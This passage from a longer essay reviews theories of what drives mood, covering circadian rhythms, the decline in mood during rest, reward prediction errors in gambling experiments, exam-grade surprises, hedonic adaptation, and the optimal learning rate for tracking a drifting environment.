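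The model also explains why people regret a bad outcome more when it follows an unusual choice. Suppose a driver takes the main road home nine times out of ten. One evening they try the back road and lose 30 minutes in traffic, while the main road is clear. The value of the situation is −3 minutes, because the driver would usually have avoided the delay. The advantage of taking the back road is therefore −30 − (−3) = −27 minutes. If the driver had taken the main road as usual and lost 30 minutes there while the back road was clear, the value would have been −27 and the advantage only −3. The same delay should lower mood nine times as much after the unusual choice.

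Psychologists already knew about these effects of missed alternatives and unusual choices, so explaining them does not test the model on new predictions. Good luck unrelated to choice would be a better test. If the starling can see that rain has loaded every tree with fruit, no tree is a better choice than the others, and on a strict reading of the model the bird's mood should not improve. Eldar and colleagues would expect it to improve, because every tree yields more than the bird expected. The wheel of fortune seems to support their prediction, since the result changed participants' mood even though they made no choice. Bennett and colleagues' model can explain this only if people treat a lucky surprise as evidence that they have been choosing well.

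## The view that mood largely follows internal rhythms

The theories so far explain changes in mood by changes in the individual's life, such as several empty fields in a row, a loss of fat or an unexpected win. But people also feel worse at some hours than at others on uneventful days. If mood largely follows an internal rhythm, a starling kept in constant dim light, with the same food always within reach, would still be more willing to fly down at certain hours.

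### Separating the body clock from the day

The time of day, the time since waking and the day's events all change together, so feeling better at 5 p.m. than at 5 a.m. doesn't show that an internal clock is responsible. By 5 p.m. most people have eaten, seen friends or colleagues and been awake for about ten hours. Anyone awake at 5 a.m. has probably slept badly or not at all.

To separate the effect of sleep on mood from that of the circadian clock, the body's roughly 24-hour timekeeper, researchers use a method called forced desynchrony, which the sleep researcher Nathaniel Kleitman devised. Volunteers live in dim light on "days" much shorter or longer than 24 hours. The clock can't adjust to this schedule, so it continues at its own pace while the times of sleep and meals shift relative to it. Over the whole stay, people are awake at every phase of the clock, sometimes soon after sleeping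 and sometimes long after. Averaging all the mood ratings from one phase therefore cancels out most of the effect of sleep.

In *Circadian rhythm in negative affect* (2020), 15 adults lived through ten "days" of 5 hours 20 minutes each. If the first began at midnight, the next five would begin at 5:20, 10:40, 16:00, 21:20 and 2:40. The first nine starting times are spaced evenly around the clock, 2 hours 40 minutes apart.

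The researchers measured positive affect (pleasant, energetic feelings such as enthusiasm) separately from negative affect (feelings such as fear and hostility). Earlier work had found a circadian rhythm only in positive affect. In this study, positive affect was lowest during the circadian night, when the body clock normally promotes sleep, and negative affect peaked sharply at the same time. *The Mind After Midnight*, a review of research on being awake at night, describes the same pattern, with positive affect lowest between 1 and 4 a.m. On Nettle and Bateson's plane, this would be a nightly move towards both low and anxious mood.

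A longer version of the experiment found less change in negative feelings. *Contrasting Effects of Sleep Restriction, Total Sleep Deprivation, and Sleep Timing* reports on 34 people who lived through seven 28-hour days, each with 9 hours 20 minutes in bed and 18 hours 40 minutes awake. All four positive moods fell as sleep moved further from its usual hours. The day of the study accounted for 14 to 24% of the variation in these moods that other factors did not explain, compared with 7 to 8% for hostility and general negative affect and about 1% for fear and guilt.

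Sleepiness may explain part of the rhythm in positive affect, because the questionnaire counts feeling alert and attentive as positive, and alertness depends strongly on the body clock. But joviality also fell, so sleepiness is unlikely to explain all of it unless tired people also find it harder to be cheerful.

*Endogenous circadian rhythms in mood and well-being* (Scheer and Chellappa, 2023) used a different method, the constant routine. Nineteen healthy adults stayed awake for 32 hours in dim light, half lying down, and every hour they ate an identical snack and rated their mood. Anxious and depressed feelings were worst around 8 to 9 a.m., four or five hours after body temperature reached its minimum, and mood was best in the evening.

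The method keeps surroundings constant, but it separates the effects of the body clock from those of time awake less well than forced desynchrony does. Participants usually woke at about 7:20, and the analysis left out the first five hours. If the 32 hours began at their usual waking time, all the ratings from 8 to 9 a.m. came from people who had been awake for about 25 hours. Scheer and Chellappa adjusted for a steady decline in mood with time awake, but if a night without sleep affects mood suddenly, exhaustion could explain some of the morning low. The evidence for a daily rhythm is stronger than the evidence for exactly when mood is lowest.

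### How much the clock matters in ordinary life

A daily rhythm in mood can be easy to detect in a laboratory, where little else is happening, and still explain little of how people feel from day to day. Shapiro, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the interplay of circadian rhythm and sleep deprivation on mood*, looked for this rhythm in 2,602 first-year doctors in the United States, whose shifts often kept them awake at unusual hours. The doctors wore Fitbits that recorded their heart rate and steps. Heart rate rises with activity but also follows a 24-hour rhythm, so the researchers could subtract the effect of activity and use the low point of the remaining rhythm to locate each doctor's circadian phase.

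Across 168,311 ratings, mood was lowest at a body-clock phase equivalent to about 5 a.m. and highest at about 5 p.m. The difference was about 0.16 standard deviations, or no more than a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. It grew with time awake, from 0.07 standard deviations in people awake for less than six hours to 0.21 in those awake for 12 to 18. In each of the three groups with plenty of ratings, the body clock explained 4% or less of the variation in mood.

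These figures may be too low, because the app asked doctors only once a day how their mood had been "today", usually in the evening, and rating the whole day would smooth out much of a daily rhythm. They could be too high, because many doctors who answered during their circadian night were presumably on night shifts, which may be unpleasant for other reasons. But if the circadian clock largely determined mood in ordinary life, we would expect a much larger effect in a sample of this size.

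Other everyday patterns look more like the effects of work and leisure. Stone, Schwartz and colleagues studied 909 women on a working day and found that positive emotions peaked at noon and in the evening, while negative emotions peaked in mid-morning and mid-afternoon. A single 24-hour rhythm would not produce two peaks, but lunch and the end of work might. The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, describes nearly a million survey responses in which people felt best in the morning and worst around midnight, almost the reverse of Scheer and Chellappa's result. People who answer surveys at midnight may differ from those who answer at breakfast, and they have also been awake longer.

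Shifting the body clock would give better evidence that it matters. *Circadian Timing Moderates Diurnal Positive Affect Rhythms in Adolescents* (2026) reports that the daily pattern of adolescents' positive feelings varies with their circadian timing. In a related experiment, Mirchandaney and colleagues studied 79 high-school students who went to bed at 1 a.m. or later at weekends. For two weeks, some got up at a fixed time, went to bed earlier, avoided blue light in the evening and wore bright-light glasses in the morning. Their positive feelings then peaked about 1.8 hours earlier relative to the control group's, but the treatment didn't reliably raise the average level of those feelings or change the size of their daily swing.

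Disturbing the clock may have a larger effect. *Circadian misalignment increases mood vulnerability in simulated shift work* found that mood worsened over four days of simulated night shifts, even though the researchers controlled food and surroundings. *Circadian Forced Desynchrony of the Master Clock Leads to Phenotypic Manifestation* found depression-like behaviour in rats kept on a 22-hour cycle of light and dark, which put groups of cells within their main clock out of sync with one another. In both cases mood fell without a run of failures, which is hard to explain if mood only summarises past rewards and threats.

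### Seasons and fortnights

Longer cycles could affect people's lives more than daily ones, since a seasonal low can last all winter. In the surveys that the Mental Elf describes, depression and anxiety were lowest in summer and highest in winter. People with seasonal affective disorder become depressed as the days shorten and recover in summer, and doctors can treat the disorder with bright light.

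Seasonal change is weak evidence for an internal rhythm, though. Winter brings cold, darkness and less time outdoors, so mood could fall in response to these conditions. To show that the rhythm is internal, researchers would have to keep people away from seasonal cues for a year or more and find that their mood still changed on schedule. The surveys also ran from 2020 to 2022, when changing pandemic restrictions could have affected mood.

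Some patients with bipolar disorder switch between depression and mania on a regular schedule. Wehr (2018), in *Bipolar mood cycles associated with lunar entrainment of a circadian rhythm*, discusses 18 patients whose mood cycles were synchronised with the surges in the moon's tides that come every two weeks. Wehr traced one patient's mood cycles to a change in the timing of sleep.

Dawn normally keeps the rhythm that controls waking to a 24-hour period. In this patient, the rhythm seemed to follow every second tide instead, which gave it a period of 24.8 hours. Such a rhythm falls about 50 minutes further behind the sun each day and takes roughly a month to come back into line. This drift disturbs sleep. Experiments suggest that disturbed sleep helps to bring on manic and depressive episodes, so a mismatch of under an hour a day could produce mood swings lasting weeks.

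Many scientists doubt that the moon affects people. *Evolutionary and physiological arguments for the existence of a circalunar clock*, which defends the idea, acknowledges that many studies have found no effect on sleep, reproduction or mental health. It replies that most of these studies counted events such as suicides or hospital admissions across a whole population, usually with one date per person. One date can't show whether a person has a cycle, and cycles at different phases would cancel out across the population.

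This is a fair criticism of the negative studies, but it doesn't establish the positive claim. There is some evidence that the moon affects sleep. Burgess, Kagan and colleagues (2022), in *Lunar cycling in sleep and mood in individuals with bipolar disorder*, cite a study of city dwellers in which the quarter with the strongest lunar rhythms slept 58 minutes less near the full moon than near the new moon. But selecting the quarter with the strongest rhythms guarantees a large difference. Likewise, eighteen patients with regular cycles can't show how common such cycles are. Their cycles are still hard to attribute to learning from rewards. The feedback loop in the momentum model can also make mood cycle, but its timing depends on learning rates and the size of rewards, so there is no reason for it to match the tides.

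### Could a clock supply a prior?

Supporters of the estimate view can reply that some changes in the environment are predictable, and a clock is a good way to prepare for them. Suppose the chance that a predator is outside is 1 in 10 by day and 1 in 4 by night, and that a false alarm is as bad as a missed predator. To justify alarm, a noise must then be more than nine times as likely with a predator as without one by day, but only more than three times as likely by night. A noise five times as likely with a predator should therefore alarm people only at night. A clock that makes people more anxious after dark would give them the right prior before they heard anything.

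Learning alone would track a daily cycle badly. If the chance of finding food rises and falls smoothly over 24 hours, and a starling revises its estimate every hour with a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate will peak about four hours late and swing only 37% as far as the true chance. A learning rate of 0.5 cuts the delay to about an hour but makes the estimate more sensitive to luck. If an internal clock predicted the regular daily change, the bird could learn slowly about everything else.

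This explains the results of the 5-hour-20-minute days rather well. Humans see poorly in the dark, so for most of our history night was probably a bad time to look for food and a dangerous time to meet a predator. Low positive affect and high negative affect would be appropriate then. It also explains why the rhythm continues in a laboratory where night is no more dangerous than day, because the clock does not respond to how safe the laboratory is.

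A low at 8 or 9 a.m. doesn't fit, since a person who is active by day should be ready to look for food by then. Exhaustion might explain it in Scheer and Chellappa's participants. Another difficulty is that a prior should change when there is enough evidence against it. People who work nights for years have had plenty of evidence that they earn their living after dark, yet their clocks often fail to adjust, because light sets the clock and success or failure at work has little effect on it.

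In the other theories, mood summarises the individual's own experience. A circadian prior would instead summarise the conditions its ancestors faced, because natural selection shaped the clock. The clock could set a baseline for each hour, and recent events could move mood above or below it. But this reply can't explain the bipolar cycles, since nothing suggests that these patients' prospects improve and collapse every fortnight. If Wehr is right, their mood swings come from a clock that is following the wrong signal.

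### Why mood falls when nothing happens

Mood can also change steadily within minutes, without any cycle. Jangraw, Keren and colleagues first noticed this in 40 adults waiting to play a gambling game online. The adults looked at a cross on the screen and occasionally rated their mood, which fell by 22% of the scale in just under ten minutes. The team's 2023 paper, *A highly replicable decline in mood during rest and simple tasks*, reports a decline in 19 groups totalling 28,482 people. In the online groups, mood fell by an average of 13.8% of the scale after 7.3 minutes of rest or simple tasks.

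This fall in mood isn't a rhythm, because it starts when the session starts, whatever the time of day, and goes in one direction. It is still hard to explain with theories based on reward history. During rest there were no new wins or losses, so the effects of earlier ones should have faded and mood should have drifted back towards its usual level. In one version of the experiment, 66 people played a gambling game in which winnings and prediction errors were random and averaged zero, and their mood fell at about the same rate as that of people who did nothing.

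Jangraw and colleagues ruled out several mundane explanations. Mood fell no faster when they asked for ratings more often, and making the ratings easier to give didn't slow the decline. How long people expected the rest to last made no difference either. People's reported boredom explained very little of the decline.

The decline disappeared when people could do what they liked. When 450 participants had seven minutes of free time, their average mood was 65.7% of the scale before and 66.6% after. Mood fell by about 8 percentage points in a comparison group that had to rest. Mood also declined more slowly among 26,896 people who played a gambling game on their phones without pay, at 0.9% of the scale per minute compared with 1.9% in the online groups. In a model that accounted for the phone players' wins, losses and expectations, the decline attributed to time alone was only about 0.13% per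 minute.

Jangraw and colleagues suggest that mood could track an opportunity cost, the value of what people could have been doing instead. Suppose a person's ordinary activities bring an average reward of 2 units a minute. Looking at a cross brings nothing, so every minute is 2 units worse than usual, even though nothing disappointing has happened. A model that calculates prediction errors only when a reward arrives would not capture this difference, but one that compares each minute's reward with the average would predict a steady fall in mood. The fall would be useful if it pushed people to find something better to do.

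This explains why free time stopped the decline, since people who can switch activities aren't missing a better alternative. It may also explain why mood fell slightly faster in people who were more sensitive to rewards and slightly slower in those at greater risk of depression, who may expect less from the alternatives, though these relationships were weak. In their free time, people most often reported thinking, reading the news and standing up, which don't seem much more rewarding than resting. Being free to choose may matter more than what people choose. If so, mood would be responding to constraint as much as to lost rewards.

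The evidence that the decline guides behaviour is mixed. People who had rested gambled less often in the first four rounds of the next game than people who had not, as we would expect if low mood made them slower to pursue uncertain rewards. But those whose mood had fallen most were no less likely to gamble than the others, and a longer rest had no greater effect than a shorter one. The difference in mood between rested and unrested players was no longer significant by the next rating, after about four rounds. Because the state barely carries over into the next activity, it may be closer to an emotion about the task than to a mood.

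The decline might build up over longer periods, though. In the forced desynchrony paper on 28-hour days, people's positive mood also declined the longer they lived in the laboratory. Days of confinement with nothing to look forward to could lower an estimate of how rewarding life is, but the participants' unusual sleep schedules could also explain the decline.

### Random change as a strategy

Some changes of mood have no apparent cause and no regular timing. They might be noise, but research on fruit flies suggests that random change can be useful. Maloney, Ye and colleagues filmed 252 flies walking in circular arenas for up to 30 days (*Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds*). Individual flies tended to favour one direction, but their preferences drifted over hours and days without any cue from the researchers and without following a 24-hour rhythm.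 Flies from different genetic lines drifted at different rates, so natural selection could in principle adjust how much a fly's behaviour drifts.

Their simplest model shows why selection might favour drift. The environment is in one of two states, and in each period it switches with probability p. Flies whose behaviour suits the current state survive, and the rest die. Suppose a fraction f of the survivors change their behaviour at random before the next period. If the environment stays the same, the fraction 1 − f survives, and if it switches, f survives. The long-run growth rate, leaving out births, is

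(1 − p) × ln(1 − f) + p × ln(f)

This is highest when f equals p. Suppose the environment switches once in ten periods. If 10% of flies change their behaviour each period, then, ignoring births, 3.9% of the population survives all ten periods (0.9⁹ × 0.1). If 1% change, 0.9% survives, and if half change, 0.1% does. If none change, the first switch kills them all.

In more realistic simulations, Maloney and colleagues found that drift did best when the environment changed substantially within a lifetime. Slower changes favoured bet-hedging, in which flies differ from birth. If changes were small or very fast, flies did best when they all suited the average conditions.

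By the same reasoning, a group of starlings might do better if some became bolder and others more cautious at random, since a few would always be ready for whatever came next. Such moods could be useful, but they wouldn't be estimates, because they wouldn't depend on what had happened to the bird. Random changes also couldn't explain a nightly low or a fortnightly cycle, which are too regular.

This strategy is less promising for mood than for turning left or right. The flies in the model have no warning of the next switch, whereas a starling can often tell from its recent catches whether its fields are improving. When such evidence is easy to get, a bird that uses it should do better than one whose mood drifts at random. No one has shown that selection favoured random drift in mood, and an apparently random change in a person's mood may just be a response to something the researchers didn't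 measure.

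## What moves human mood: rewards, surprises and the order of events

Imagine three market traders who each take £300 over five days. The first takes £60 every day. The second takes £20 on the first day, rising by £20 a day to £100, and the third takes the same amounts in reverse order. All three began the week expecting £60 a day. The theories disagree about who should be in the best mood on the fifth evening.

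If mood reflects reserves, all three should feel the same, because they have taken the same amount of money. If it estimates how rich the surroundings are, it should follow a running estimate of daily takings. If it tracks momentum, it should follow the average of recent surprises. With learning rates of 0.5, the three quantities come out as follows:

| What mood tracks | Steady takings | Rising takings | Falling takings |
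|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves (money taken so far) | £300 | £300 | £300 |
| Surroundings (expected takings per day) | £60 | £82.50 | £37.50 |
| Momentum (average recent surprise) | £0 | +£26 | −£26 |

On the goal-centred view, the answer depends on what the traders want. If each needs £90 a day to keep the stall, the trader with falling takings has the most reason to give up. If mood follows a body clock, all three traders should feel the same at the same hour.

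The surroundings and momentum views predict the same ordering of the traders' moods on the fifth evening, so moods that evening can't distinguish the two views, but moods over the following weeks could. If takings then stay at £100 for the second trader and £20 for the third, the surroundings view predicts that their moods will remain far apart, while the momentum view predicts that both will return to neutral. Most experiments on human mood last less than an hour, so they have mainly tested whether mood follows accumulated money or recent surprises.

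### The happiness equation

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked 26 people to make 150 choices between a certain sum of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, the participants rated how happy they were at that moment. The researchers explained the ratings with this equation:

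happiness = w₀ + w₁ × Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ × Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ × Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

The current trial is t, and each sum runs over every trial j up to t. CR is the certain reward, if the person took it. If they gambled instead, EV is the gamble's expected value, or average payout, and RPE is the prediction error, the difference between the actual payout and that average. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how strongly each of these affects happiness, and w₀ is the person's baseline.

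The forgetting factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes older trials count for less. It averaged 0.61, so a win five trials ago had 8% of the effect of a win on the current trial (0.61⁵ ≈ 0.08). The factor varied a good deal between people. At 0.8, the older win would have 33% of the effect of a current one, and at 0.4 it would have 1%.

The same outcome can raise or lower happiness, depending on the gamble. Suppose someone's weights are 4 for expected value and 6 for surprise, in points of happiness per pound. A gamble with equal chances of £0 and £2 has an expected value of £1. Winning changes happiness by 4 + 6 = 10 points, and getting nothing changes it by 4 − 6 = −2. If the gamble is instead between £0 and a loss of £2, its expected value is −£1, and getting nothing changes happiness by −4 + 6 = 2 points.

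The participants' money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51, but their happiness did not rise. It averaged 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The equation explained 47% of the variation in their happiness ratings. All three weights were positive on average, and the weight on surprise was larger than the weight on expected value.

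People might have lost track of their winnings, so Rutledge and colleagues ran another version that always displayed the total. Total earnings were then somewhat related to the change in happiness, but the last ten trials seemed to account for the relationship. This version had only 22 participants, so a modest effect of total earnings could have gone undetected.

A third version hid the results of half the gambles. Choosing a gamble with a good expected value made people happier even when they never learned how it turned out. So good prospects can improve mood before any reward arrives, as we would expect if mood partly estimates how rewarding the situation is. Eldar and colleagues argue instead that being offered a good gamble is itself a pleasant surprise, so the effect of expected value is another kind of prediction error. A later experiment, *Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations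 Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence*, supports them. Once the analysis included surprises about whole blocks of trials as well as single ones, expectations and outcomes had a negligible effect of their own.

The basic result holds up well. Rutledge and colleagues put a shorter version of the game on smartphones, where 18,420 unpaid players gave more than 200,000 ratings. When they split the players into 92 groups of 200, all three weights were positive in every group, and surprise outweighed expected value in 91. FORRT, which keeps a database of replication attempts, lists a preregistered replication by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues that mostly confirmed the findings.

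This is evidence against the idea that mood follows accumulated wealth, at least for small amounts. It is weaker evidence against the reserves view, because a gain of £8.51 is unlikely to take anyone past a threshold that matters to them, such as having enough to pay the rent. The game also doesn't test the surroundings view directly, because the gambles were about as generous at the end as at the beginning.

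### Surprises that teach something

In that game, people knew the odds. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, studied what happens when people have to learn them. In each trial, the 75 participants bet on one of two racing cars. The screen showed how many points each car would earn them if it won, but they had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. In the stable task, one car won 80% of the time throughout. In the volatile task, the two cars swapped odds every 20 trials.

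The size of the prize varied at random, so people could learn nothing about the cars from it. This let Blain and Rutledge compare two kinds of surprise. Suppose someone thinks their car has an 80% chance of winning, and it wins. The surprise about the probability is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, whatever the prize. The surprise about the reward is 2 points if the prize was 10 (10 − 8), but 16 points if the prize was 80 (80 − 64).

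Happiness followed the surprise about probability more closely than the surprise about reward. In the stable task, the surprise about probability explained 50% of the variation in happiness ratings, compared with 38% for the surprise about reward. In the volatile task, the figures were 44% and 39%. Yet people did consider prize size when choosing. When the car less likely to win was the better bet because it paid more, they chose it 61% of the time in the stable task and 76% in the volatile one.

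Blain and Rutledge conclude that mood responds to whatever is relevant to learning. This would suit any theory in which mood helps an individual keep track of its environment, but a simpler explanation is that people may just have liked winning races. A model that used only recent wins and losses, without expectations, fitted the ratings almost as well in the stable task and slightly better in the volatile one. The points may also have meant little to people, since everyone received £10 for taking part. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because reward size did affect the smartphone players, who played for points without any pay.

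The volatile task raises another difficulty for the idea that mood is a well-designed estimate. When the odds kept changing, people sensibly learned faster, with their average learning rate rising from 0.16 to 0.47. But the forgetting factor for happiness rose slightly, from 0.59 to 0.63, when it should have fallen. People's forgetting factors in the two tasks were correlated, so how long a result affects someone's mood may be a fairly stable trait.

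Comparing the tasks also gives slight evidence that the level of reward matters. People chose the better car 81% of the time in the stable task and 63% in the volatile one, so they should have won about 68% and 58% of their races. Average happiness was 55 in the stable task and 49.5 in the volatile one. The surroundings view predicts a difference like this, but a strict momentum view does not, since neither task had a lasting upward trend. However, the volatile task was also more confusing, which could have lowered mood by itself.

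### Why a good start might matter

The happiness equation gives recent events the most weight, as does any running estimate with a fixed learning rate. If the learning rate is 0.1, the latest of 20 results counts more than seven times as much as the first. In *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood*, Keren, Zheng and colleagues (2021) report instead that early events have more influence than recent ones.

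The "primacy" model replaces the expectation in the original equation, which was the average payout of the gamble on the screen, with the average of everything the person has received so far. Mood then depends on the sum of past expectations and the sum of past surprises, with the usual forgetting factor.

An early result counts for more because it enters more of these averages. After four trials, the first result has been all of the expectation for trial two, half of that for trial three and a third of that for trial four. If forgetting is ignored, its total weight is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83. The second result has a weight of 0.83, the third has 0.33, and the fourth has not yet entered any expectation.

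Keren and colleagues tested the model on gambling games with three kinds of reward sequence. Surprises came at random in one. In another, they came in a mostly good block, a mostly bad block and another mostly good block. In the third, the computer adjusted the surprises after each rating to push the person's mood as high or as low as possible. The researchers predicted each mood rating from the earlier ones and compared the typical squared error:

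| Game and participants | Error, original model | Error, primacy model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, adults | 0.0171 | 0.0165 | 4% |
| Fixed blocks, adults | 0.0097 | 0.0088 | 9% |
| Adjusted blocks, adults | 0.0160 | 0.0137 | 14% |
| Adjusted blocks, adolescents | 0.0077 | 0.0066 | 14% |
| Adjusted blocks, depressed adolescents | 0.0072 | 0.0043 | 40% |

The random game is the fairest test, and the primacy model's advantage there was small. The other games always began with a good block, so it is hard to tell whether early events or good events had the longer-lasting effect. Keren and colleagues acknowledge this problem but point out that the primacy model also did better in the random game.

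Even in the primacy model, early events don't necessarily matter more overall. Each trial contributes

a × expectation + b × surprise

where a and b are the two weights. A surprise is the outcome minus the expectation, so this is the same as

b × outcome + (a − b) × expectation

The first part gives more weight to recent outcomes because of the forgetting factor. Only the second part gives more weight to early ones, and it would disappear if a and b were equal. Keren and colleagues found that a was larger than b, so the average of earlier outcomes improved mood in addition to the effect of recent outcomes. They caution that their model doesn't establish that early events matter more than recent ones overall.

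This still fits poorly with theories in which mood is a single running average that favours recent events. Mood seems to include a longer memory of how the whole session has gone. If the odds never change, averaging all past results equally is the best way to learn them, and the first few results in a new place are especially informative because the person knows nothing else about it. But in the games with blocks, conditions changed twice, so a person whose mood still depended on the first block would be slow to notice that things had got worse.

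### Exam grades and moods that last for days

Outside the laboratory, surprises affect mood for more than a few minutes. Villano and colleagues (2020), cited by Blain and Rutledge as real-world support, followed 249 university students through a semester. The students predicted their grade shortly after each midterm exam. After seeing the actual grade, they reported their feelings every 45 minutes for about eight hours.

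In the 156 students whose data the researchers used to confirm their model, getting a higher grade than expected increased positive feelings and reduced negative ones. The grade itself had no detectable effect on positive feelings, though higher grades slightly reduced negative ones. The effect of a surprise halved in 6 to 6.5 hours for positive feelings and in 8 to 8.5 hours for negative ones.

These results probably understate the effect of the grade. The students made their predictions after the exam, so those who had done badly might already have lowered their expectations and felt some of the disappointment before the grade arrived.

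The results of a follow-up study of students' grades conflict with one part of the momentum theory. Vandendriessche and Palminteri (2023), in *Neurocognitive biases from the lab to real life*, explain that students changed their expectations more after good surprises than after bad ones. Eldar and colleagues had suggested that this imbalance could cause lasting low mood by making people too optimistic and therefore often disappointed, and that most people might have the opposite bias. If the imbalance is common among ordinary students, it can't be enough to cause depression.

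A more recent week-long smartphone experiment by Eldar and others tried to forecast mood from how people were learning. Participants played a learning game while wearable sensors recorded their brain activity and heart rate. Their choices revealed a fast learning process and a slow one, and the researchers measured how clearly prediction errors from each showed up in the recordings. Mood tended to improve a few hours after errors from the fast process showed up more clearly, and a day after errors from the slow one did.

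In the happiness equation, mood changes after a surprise. Here, mood improved after a person became more responsive to surprises, before anyone knew what the next surprises would be. This could fit the momentum theory if a more responsive person gets more out of good events. But something else, such as a good night's sleep, might improve both.

The programme for *Mood-As-Momentum* (2026), a symposium at the Association for Psychological Science convention, describes a larger four-week mobile experiment. Eldar, Michael Hallquist and Alexandre Dombrovski were to present evidence that stronger learning from rewards and punishments predicts changes in mood. The programme gives no figures for the accuracy of these predictions.

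In *Evaluating the ecological validity and mechanism of a generative model-based decomposition*, Yan, Halahakoon and Browning (2026) also compared a learning task with reports from daily life in 339 people. They separated brief reactions to rewards from more sustained shifts in feeling. This seems useful, because a model with one forgetting factor treats both as the same process.

### Do people get used to lasting hardship?

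Expectations have time to adjust during a long illness or years without work, much as in the traders' later weeks. Eldar and colleagues point out that happiness eventually returns to its usual level even after large changes such as a lottery win. Rutledge and colleagues relate this adaptation, known as the hedonic treadmill, to expectations catching up with rewards. If people always adapted completely, the level of reward would have no lasting effect on mood.

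Surveys that question the same people every year suggest that people often don't fully adapt to misfortune. Lucas, Clark and colleagues reported in 2004 that Germans who lost their jobs became much less satisfied with life and then partly recovered, but on average did not return to their earlier level even after finding new work. Lucas found in 2007 that long-term disability was followed by a lasting drop in satisfaction. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi found in 2016 that people in Germany adapted very little to poverty.

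These findings favour the surroundings and reserves views, since a poor or disabled person can have few resources and bad prospects for years without things getting any worse. The momentum view could plausibly explain the findings on unemployment, because unemployed people keep meeting new disappointments, such as rejected job applications and unexpected bills. It is a less plausible explanation for a stable disability, where people have had years to learn what to expect. The surveys also mainly measured satisfaction with life, which is a judgement rather than a mood. Someone can be in a good mood one evening and still think their life is going badly.

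The happiness equation can't settle the matter, because its baseline, w₀, absorbs anything that stays the same throughout a short game. In Keren and colleagues' data, people with more depressive symptoms began the game in a much worse mood, with correlations of −0.62 in adolescents and −0.69 in adults. Blain and Rutledge also found lower baselines in people with more symptoms, but only in the volatile task. So the equation explains how mood moves around a person's baseline but not why some people's baselines are so low, which is the main thing a theory of lasting low mood needs to explain.

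### How much do these games reveal about mood?

The share of mood variation that these models explain differs between experiments and applies only to changes during a game. When Rutledge and colleagues used the weights from the scanner experiment to predict ratings in their other experiments, the typical figure was at least 23%, about half of the original 47%. In *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*, a simpler equation based only on past rewards explained 26%. A game removes most of what affects mood in ordinary life, such as other people, so recent wins would probably explain much less outside one. Some of the change during a game also comes from time alone, since mood declines as people do simple tasks.

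In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (2026), Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues tested 163 people twice, two weeks apart. Participants' baseline mood and the weight they gave to past feedback were reasonably stable. The effect of mood on how people perceive feedback was harder to estimate, which is a problem for the momentum theory because it depends on this effect.

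A bigger problem is that the question "How happy are you at this moment?" may not measure mood. In Rutledge and colleagues' game, the effect of a win fell by half in fewer than two trials, or less than a minute. Such a brief effect is closer to an emotion than a mood, as the two are usually distinguished. The effect of the exam results lasted hundreds of times longer, which suggests that how long an event affects people depends on how important it is or how soon something else happens.

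Asking people about longer periods wouldn't necessarily help. *Current Mood vs. Recalled Impacts of Current Moods after Exposures to Sequences* discusses evidence that people can't recall their past moods directly and have to reconstruct them from the events they remember. Their answers would then partly reflect their theories about what should have made them happy.

Ratings also don't measure how mood affects what people do next, which is what matters most to the evolutionary theories. A person might report feeling much happier after a win but be no more willing to pursue an uncertain reward elsewhere. To test this, researchers would need to give people a run of wins or losses, then a decision about something unrelated, and check whether the amount of evidence they required before acting had changed along with their ratings.

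## How slowly the estimate should change

An exam result affects mood for far longer than a win in a gambling game does. Updating the estimate slowly keeps it from overreacting to luck, because it averages over more outcomes, but also leaves it out of date for longer when conditions change. The best speed depends on how quickly conditions change and how much can be learned from a single outcome.

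### The best learning rate

Suppose the number of grubs a starling can expect to find in a day drifts at random. The daily change in this number has a variance (average squared deviation) of q, so a q of 25 means a typical change of about 5 grubs. The bird sees only its actual catch, which differs from the expected number through luck, with a variance of r. The speed of the drift is called the environment's volatility, and the luck is called outcome noise.

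The best way to track the true yield is a method called the Kalman filter, which Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation*, take as their starting point. It works like the running estimate of grubs per day, except that the learning rate depends on how unsure the bird is. If P is the variance of the bird's error just before it sees the day's catch, then

learning rate = P / (P + r)

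A bird that is very unsure of the yield should mostly believe the catch, while a bird whose catches depend heavily on luck should mostly keep its old estimate. Learning from the catch reduces the variance of its error to P × r / (P + r), and the next day's drift adds q. Eventually the two effects balance:

P = P × r / (P + r) + q

Multiplying both sides by P + r gives P² = q × (P + r), and the positive solution is

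P = [q + √(q² + 4qr)] / 2

Suppose r is 100, so that luck typically adds or removes about 10 grubs. If q is 1, P is about 10.5 and the best learning rate is 10.5/110.5, or about 0.10. If q is 25, P is about 64 and the best rate is about 0.39. After a catch 20 grubs below expectation, the bird should lower its estimate by about 2 grubs in the slowly drifting world and about 8 in the faster one. The influence of that bad day halves in about a week at the lower rate and in less than a day and a half at the higher one.

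Using the wrong rate is expensive in both directions. The typical error in the bird's estimate, in grubs per day, is as follows:

| How the yield drifts | Learning rate of 0.10 | Learning rate of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (q = 1) | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Quickly (q = 25) | 11.7 | 8.0 |

The estimate should change slowly when conditions persist and single outcomes are weak evidence about them. This plausibly describes much of a starling's life, since its prospects depend on the season, its territory and its health, while the result of any one search depends largely on luck. If conditions never changed, the best rate of updating would eventually fall to zero, which fits Nettle and Bateson's point about intermediate autocorrelation.

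The best rate is also higher at first in an unfamiliar place. If a newly arrived bird's first guess is typically off by 20 grubs, its learning rate in the slowly drifting world should be 0.80 on the first day, 0.45 on the second and 0.31 on the third, before settling near 0.10. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) finds the same trade-off in a more general tracking problem, where larger corrections reduce the error from a bad starting point and from lagging behind a moving target but increase the error from noise.

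### Telling change from bad luck

To use the formula, the starling would need to know q and r, and it can't observe either. Both make its catches harder to predict, but volatility should raise the learning rate, while outcome noise should lower it.

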